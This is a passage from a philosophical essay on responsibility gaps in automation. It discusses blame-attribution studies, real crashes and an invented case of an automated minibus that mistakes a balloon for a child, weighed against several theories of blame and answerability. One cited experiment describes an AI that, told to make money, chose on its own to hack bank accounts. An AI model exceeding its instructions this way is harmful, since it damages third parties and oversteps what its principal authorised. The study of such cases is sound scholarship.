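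The second experiment also varied whether the program met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions. When it didn't, participants blamed the hospital's board and IT staff more, but they didn't blame the nurse any less. This could be a moral crumple zone, since participants made no allowance for the nurse having to work with a badly designed system. Or they may have sensibly refused to treat blame as a fixed amount to be divided. The bad design doesn't excuse the nurse if the mistake was easy to spot, but if the design made it hard to spot, the nurse deserved more sympathy than participants showed.

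The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues is another case in which blame was not a fixed amount divided among the parties. Operators with only one available action felt less responsible than the other operators, but they did not hold the AI or its developer any more responsible.

People may also blame whoever carried out the harmful act, human or not. In one experiment from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI told a person to make money, and the person decided to hack into bank accounts. In the reverse case, a person gave the instruction and the AI decided to hack. Participants put more blame on the hacker in both cases. That seems fair, because the instruction did not mention hacking. But the same habit would mislead people if an operator had merely followed a machine's bad advice and pressed a button.

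Other findings point the opposite way. *The Double Standard of Ownership* notes that people generally blame artificial agents less than humans, yet often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) contrasts Awad and Levine's results with those of Franklin and colleagues, who found more blame for automated drivers in every situation they tested. The two results are compatible, because people may judge a machine harshly when it drives alone and more gently when a human in the car can share the blame. Research summarised in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) found that people hold humans less responsible as cars become more automated, partly because they think the humans have less control, but still assign them some responsibility at high levels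 of automation.

Legal procedure can also shift blame onto people. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* examines how mock jurors reassign fault for harm by a generative AI system when they can no longer assign any to the AI, and uses the term "blame leakage". Suppose a juror would give 40 percent of the fault to the AI, 40 percent to its maker and 20 percent to the user. If the law doesn't allow any fault for the AI, the juror has to reassign its 40 percent. If it all goes to the user, the user's share triples to 60 percent, although the user did nothing worse. The juror should probably give most of it to the maker, who designed the AI, but the percentages don't guarantee that.

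### What a conviction proves

If people blame operators too readily, a conviction doesn't prove that there was no responsibility gap. If an operator, through no fault of their own, could not have prevented the harm, convicting them punishes an innocent person and leaves the gap in place. This is the scapegoating that Danaher fears.

He also warns that companies could learn to direct blame away from themselves. In one experiment he cites, people held a delivery robot more responsible when it acted more autonomously, and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. A company might therefore have an incentive to build robots that don't explain their actions. This would be bad even if it satisfied the victims, because people would be blaming a machine for decisions its makers could have changed.

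But not every blamed operator is a scapegoat. Vasquez, the test driver in Tempe, could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe if she had been watching the road. Elish, who wrote before the NTSB published its full findings, was right that Uber's software and the difficulty of the job deserved more attention. But the findings make it hard to maintain that Vasquez lacked the relevant kind of control. In the Benavides case, McGee could have left his phone on the floor. Elish herself says that the Air France pilots had enough information to react, although their training and the aircraft's design had prepared them badly.

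We can tell a culprit from a scapegoat by establishing, before looking at the verdict, what the operator could have done. The Three Mile Island operators could have left the pumps on, but their instruments gave them a reason to switch the pumps off, whereas Vasquez had no comparable reason to look away from the road.

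## Harm that remains when every supervisor took due care

An automated minibus is driving through a town centre at 30 km/h while an attendant on board watches the road with a hand on the stop button. A foil balloon drifts across the lane. The software classifies the balloon as a child and steers onto the pavement, where the bus kills a man who is waiting to cross. The impact comes 0.7 seconds after the swerve begins, and the attendant presses the button too late.

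In Tempe and Key Largo, some people should have done better. This invented case deliberately includes no such people. The manufacturer had tested the software with thousands of drifting objects, including balloons, and found no dangerous swerves. The regulator had approved the route, the operating company had installed every update, and no bus had done anything like this before. Investigators find that the software makes the mistake only when low sun and a wet road combine in an unusual way. Per kilometre, the buses kill far fewer people than the human drivers they replaced. The dead man's daughter asks who is to blame.

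### The view that it was an accident

Köhler would say that nobody is responsible. The risk was low and everyone took due care, so he would treat the death as an accident, as if a well-made ladder had broken.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, go further and deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that either no one is to blame for the harm, or designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call these people "enablers" and point out that the person to blame for a harm need not be the one who did it. Someone who sabotages a car may be to blame for a crash that happens while somebody else is driving. Similarly, an engineer who had skipped the balloon tests might be to blame for the man's death. But nobody skipped them, so on this view no one is to blame.

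They also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which a machine did something for which blame is fitting, but no human being can be blamed. Their argument is roughly this:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.

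Therefore, the two halves of the definition cannot both be true.

The second premise is open to doubt. If a man dies penniless, it seems natural to say that his creditors are still owed their money, although nobody can pay them, but one could reply that the debt dies with him. Even if the argument works, it defeats only one definition of a gap. Da Silva defines a gap as a mismatch between intuitions and theories, which can exist even if the intuitions are wrong.

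### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is control. They use "control gap" for cases where an agent's actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or at least imitate. "Moral control" is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A minibus can't do this, but its makers can build it to behave as if it could.

They explain how much control is enough by comparing two drivers. A sober driver crashes because the sun is in her eyes. She was neither negligent nor reckless, and the risk she imposed on others was acceptable, however terrible the crash. A drunk driver imposes an unacceptable risk. In general, an agent has a control gap exactly when the risk it poses is morally unacceptable for an agent of its type. The limit may be stricter for machines, because we forgive some flaws in people that we need not accept in a product.

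Enablers have a duty to prevent or close these gaps. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest four ways to do so: making the machine a moral agent, giving people meaningful control over it, engineering it to be safer, and using social control. The duty covers where the machine operates as well as how it works, so it also falls on regulators and road authorities.

Whether the minibus has a control gap therefore depends on the risk it poses, not on whether it has killed anyone. Suppose the acceptable limit is one death per 20 million kilometres. If the buses really cause one death per 50 million kilometres, there is no control gap, and the man's death resulted from an acceptable risk. If the dangerous combination of sun and water is much more common than anybody could have known, and the true rate is one death per 10 million kilometres, there is a control gap, but still nobody is to blame for it.

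That changes once the investigators report. If the company keeps running the buses on sunny, wet mornings without fixing the fault, and another balloon triggers it, the company can no longer say it didn't know.

The control gap is a useful idea for a regulator deciding whether the buses should keep running, but it doesn't answer the daughter's question about what already happened. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) also has difficulty with cases like hers. It argues that any accountability gap created by AI comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and is not inherent in the technology. This may well be true of most military disasters, but here there was no negligent choice, and the deliberate choice to run the buses was a good one.

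In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others. An "epistemic responsibility gap" is the difficulty of identifying who is to blame. A "control misalignment" occurs when control is not distributed as it should be. In the minibus case, there is an epistemic gap until the investigators report, because the daughter can't tell whether an engineer was careless. Their report closes the gap, even though nobody was to blame. A control misalignment might exist if the attendant was supposed to prevent sudden swerves but had no time to do so.

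People can do something about both of these problems, which is a good reason to name them separately. The first name is a little confusing, though, because many philosophers insist that a responsibility gap is different from not knowing who is to blame. If the investigators find that control was distributed sensibly, neither concept applies to the daughter's complaint any more. Someone who thinks her complaint is justified will say that the new concepts leave out the original problem.

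### Does it matter that the machine made a choice?

If a tree had fallen on the man, his daughter might have been just as angry, but few people would think somebody ought to be to blame. The minibus seems different because it could have braked or carried on. People would severely blame a human driver who steered onto an occupied pavement to avoid a balloon. This looks like a responsibility gap by Himmelreich's three-part test.

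Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this reasoning "the anthropomorphic mistake". They think a young child is a better comparison than an adult because the minibus lacks moral agency, and we don't blame young children. That seems right about the bus itself. But we would blame anyone who let a child drive a bus, so we still have to ask whether the people who put the minibus on the road are to blame. They are blameless only because the minibus, unlike the child, drives well.

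Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, raises a different objection, that Himmelreich's test doesn't specify the human well enough. One human driver might see a balloon and swerve into the man anyway. Another, dazzled by the low sun, might mistake the balloon for a child and have a fraction of a second to react. The first is plainly to blame, while the second probably has a good excuse. The software's mistake was more like the second driver's. Even if we compare it with the first driver's, our reason for blaming him doesn't apply, because he ignored what he could see and the minibus had not recognised the balloon.

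We can also test whether the machine's choice matters by removing it. Suppose the software works perfectly, but a steering rod breaks because of a hidden flaw, and the bus swerves and kills the same man. The engineers were just as careful and the risk was just as low. If the software's choice gave us an additional reason to blame someone, somebody should deserve more blame for the balloon crash than for the broken rod. It is hard to see who, since everyone behaved equally well in both cases. This suggests that the choice makes us want to blame someone more without giving us more reason to.

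Someone who believes there is a responsibility gap could reply that the town used to have a driver whose duty was to look before steering onto the pavement. When the machine took over, this duty disappeared along with the person who could be blamed for neglecting it. I think this is the best argument for the gap, because something has changed. But it supports requiring other people to take over the driver's duties, by testing the software, limiting the machine's speed and finding out why it failed. It gives us no reason to blame them once they have done all that properly.

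Not everyone will accept this distinction between a demand and a wish. *Responsibility gaps and technology* argues that a key question in the dispute is the old one of how much weight to give the "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and gratitude. If these attitudes help determine who is responsible, the daughter's resentment carries some weight by itself, but if they are only responses to wrongdoing, it is understandable but has no proper target. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* instead examines how victims can make sense of what happened to them, and gives these attitudes an important role in that. An explanation of the swerve might help the daughter make sense of it even if it identified no culprit.

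### Why a gap would be bad

Even if the minibus case is a responsibility gap, Königs asks why we should worry about it. He defines a gap as a case in which an autonomous system's autonomy makes it unfair to blame anyone for what the system did. He does not require that blame be fitting, so the argument from incoherence doesn't apply to his definition.

He accepts that such gaps may exist, but only where nobody acted carelessly or maliciously. He therefore challenges people who believe in gaps to describe conduct that is blameless when an autonomous machine does the harm but would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine did it. The minibus doesn't clearly meet this challenge, because we also wouldn't blame the careful maker of an ordinary bus for a hidden steering flaw.

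The most obvious worry about responsibility gaps is that people will stop taking care if nobody can blame them, punish them or make them pay. Königs replies that anyone who is careless can still be blamed, punished and made to pay. The minibus manufacturer escapes blame because it did the tests, so the excuse gives it no incentive to skip them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks add that anyone who deliberately used a machine to escape blame would therefore be indirectly to blame.

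This reply is convincing if we know what due care is. Königs admits that it's hard to say how much effort people should put into reducing the risks of a new technology, or which risks they should anticipate. Some careless people will therefore escape blame, and some careful people will be blamed. A company could exploit the unclear standard by testing only what the regulator asks for and calling everything else unforeseeable, and it might be to blame without anyone being able to show it.

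Sparrow worried that such deaths show a lack of respect for the enemy, and one could say something similar about the man on the pavement. Königs answers that respect can be shown in other ways, such as with monuments or a minute's silence, and that the most powerful way is to avoid killing people. He also points out that whether an army has spared civilians depends on whom it attacked, not on whether anybody can be blamed. I agree that a town shows more respect for pedestrians by using the safer buses. But the daughter should still be told why the bus left the road, and a monument would not make up for failing to tell her.

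That leaves the frustrated wish to blame, which underlies Danaher's retribution gap. Königs thinks it would be odd to want more people to be blameworthy just to satisfy this wish. He is surely right that nobody should hope an engineer skipped a test. But the wish can still do harm if it leads people to blame the attendant because he or she was the only person they saw on the bus.

### Duties that people may disown

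Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, agrees that there is no gap in culpability, but argues that there are gaps in accountability and active responsibility. Harm is blameless if the person involved did not intend it, was neither negligent nor reckless, and could not control the accident. Khomkhunsorn holds that in other cases some human has failed, because people can control a system through its design without directing everything it does.

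Khomkhunsorn says that "morally unacceptable harm" by an AI system reflects a human failure. This doesn't establish that someone is always to blame when blame is warranted. The death of a man on a pavement sounds unacceptable, but we can't infer from it that an engineer failed. We have to look at what the engineer did, and in this case we find nothing wrong.

The argument about the remaining gaps is more persuasive. Khomkhunsorn worries that people who work with automation stop seeing its results as their own, partly because they can't see how it reaches decisions and partly because they come to think the machine is in charge. The lead engineer might tell the daughter that "the software did it" and leave. The company might decide that, since nobody was to blame, nobody needs to look for other objects the software could mistake for a child. The engineer would be failing in accountability and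 the company in active responsibility, although neither was to blame for the death.

These gaps differ from the one that worried Matthias because here the engineer and the company have duties and are ignoring them, so we can blame them for that. An exception is when nobody can give an explanation. If the engineers can't work out why the software confused a balloon with a child, they can explain how they tested it and what they will change, but part of the daughter's question will remain unanswered.

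Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise "deflationism", which dismisses the responsibility gap as a false problem. Their criticism is fair against anyone who concludes that nothing more is owed to the daughter because no one is to blame. It has less force against the accident view itself, which can accept all these duties.

### Taking responsibility voluntarily

If nobody is responsible, perhaps someone could volunteer. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose that a person of high military or political standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do. This person need not have caused the harm in any other way. Champagne and Tonkens compare the connection to the one between a word and the thing it stands for, which exists only because people agree on it. They recognise that this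 resembles scapegoating, but think that informed consent makes it fair. The volunteer gets the prestige of high office and in return accepts blame and punishment for things they can't control. (They don't endorse using such weapons, and are thinking of robots that choose their own goals, which are far more independent than a minibus.)

Suppose the town's transport director has signed such a check for the minibuses. After the crash, everyone knows whom to blame, but it isn't clear that she deserves it. She did nothing wrong that day, and signing the check didn't cause anyone's death.

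Kiener (2025), in a book about what he calls the "Lorry Driver Paradox", also thinks people may be able to take responsibility at will, but he has argued that they can't take on blame this way. Blame requires a fault. The director's signature adds nothing if she was at fault, because she was to blame anyway, and it can't make her blameworthy if she wasn't, any more than people can make themselves worthy of hatred by saying they are.

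A patient who consents to an operation accepts its risks, but he gives up only his complaint about harm to himself. He doesn't become guilty if the operation goes wrong, and he can't give up someone else's complaint. Comparing the director to such a patient therefore doesn't show that the director is guilty, or that the director's signature settles the matter for the daughter, who never agreed that it would.

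Kiener thinks people can take on answerability, which may bring further duties to apologise or help prevent similar harm. The ability to do this would be a "normative power", like the power to make a promise. You may have no duty to help a friend move house until you promise to. Promises are valuable partly because they give the other person a say over what you must do. Your friend, for example, can release you from your promise. Similarly, an engineer who says "I will answer for this" gives the daughter a claim that she can press or drop.

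Unlike the blank check, this can happen after the harm. Kiener restricts it to people involved in developing or using the machine, because an apology from a stranger would mean little and might be insulting. Their closeness to the event and the importance of their contribution both matter. The attendant was closest to the man's death, but the lead engineer can probably say more about why it happened.

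So a speech act can create a duty to answer, but it cannot create blame. That seems right to me. Similarly, ministers sometimes resign over departmental failures they could not have prevented, and we can respect them for it without thinking them guilty.

One difficulty is that the engineer may refuse to volunteer, which would leave the daughter with nothing. Kiener replies that volunteering can sometimes be a moral duty, and that an employer could make answerability a condition of certain jobs. This would be much less harsh than making people accept punishment in advance. A second difficulty is that the daughter's need for an answer may be strong enough to create a duty without anyone's consent. On the account of strict answerability that Kiener defends elsewhere, the engineer is already answerable because she helped cause a death she had a duty to guard against, so volunteering would mainly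 settle who should speak first.

### What a "smaller" gap could mean

The claim that supervision makes the responsibility gap smaller could mean at least three things. There might be fewer cases in which nobody is responsible. There might be less unassigned blame in each case, for instance if an engineer deserves some blame for a death but less than a human driver would have deserved. Or fewer kinds of responsibility might be missing, as when nobody deserves blame but the company explains the crash and fixes the software.

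| View | Is the minibus death a gap? | What could become smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Such deaths are accidents | No | Only the control gap, since no blame is missing |
| A human driver would have been blamed | Yes, if the right comparison is a driver who sees the balloon clearly | The number of cases, or the unassigned blame in each |
| Gaps arise only without carelessness, because of autonomy | Possibly | The number of cases, though this matters little |
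| A gap means not knowing who is to blame | Only until the investigators report | The number of unsolved cases |
| Accountability and active responsibility are what is missing | Only if people disown the death | The kinds of responsibility missing |
| An official accepts all blame in advance | Not if someone has signed | The number of cases, if such blame is possible |
| People volunteer to answer | For blame, perhaps; for answers, not once someone volunteers | The kinds of responsibility missing |

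Gong would instead hold the operating company responsible, because it gave up control on purpose and expected to profit. That would leave no responsibility gap to shrink.

The comparison with human drivers also matters. Suppose the town's human drivers killed ten people in a decade, seven through carelessness and three in pure accidents. Over the same period, the minibuses kill four, one because of a careless mechanic and three in cases like the balloon. If the balloon cases are responsibility gaps, the number of gaps has risen from none to three, although six fewer people have died.

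Now suppose the town slows the buses down, so that an alert attendant could prevent two of those three deaths. If the attendants are alert, two more people live and one responsibility gap remains. If the attendants are asleep, all three people die, but there is still only one gap, because somebody is to blame for the other two deaths.
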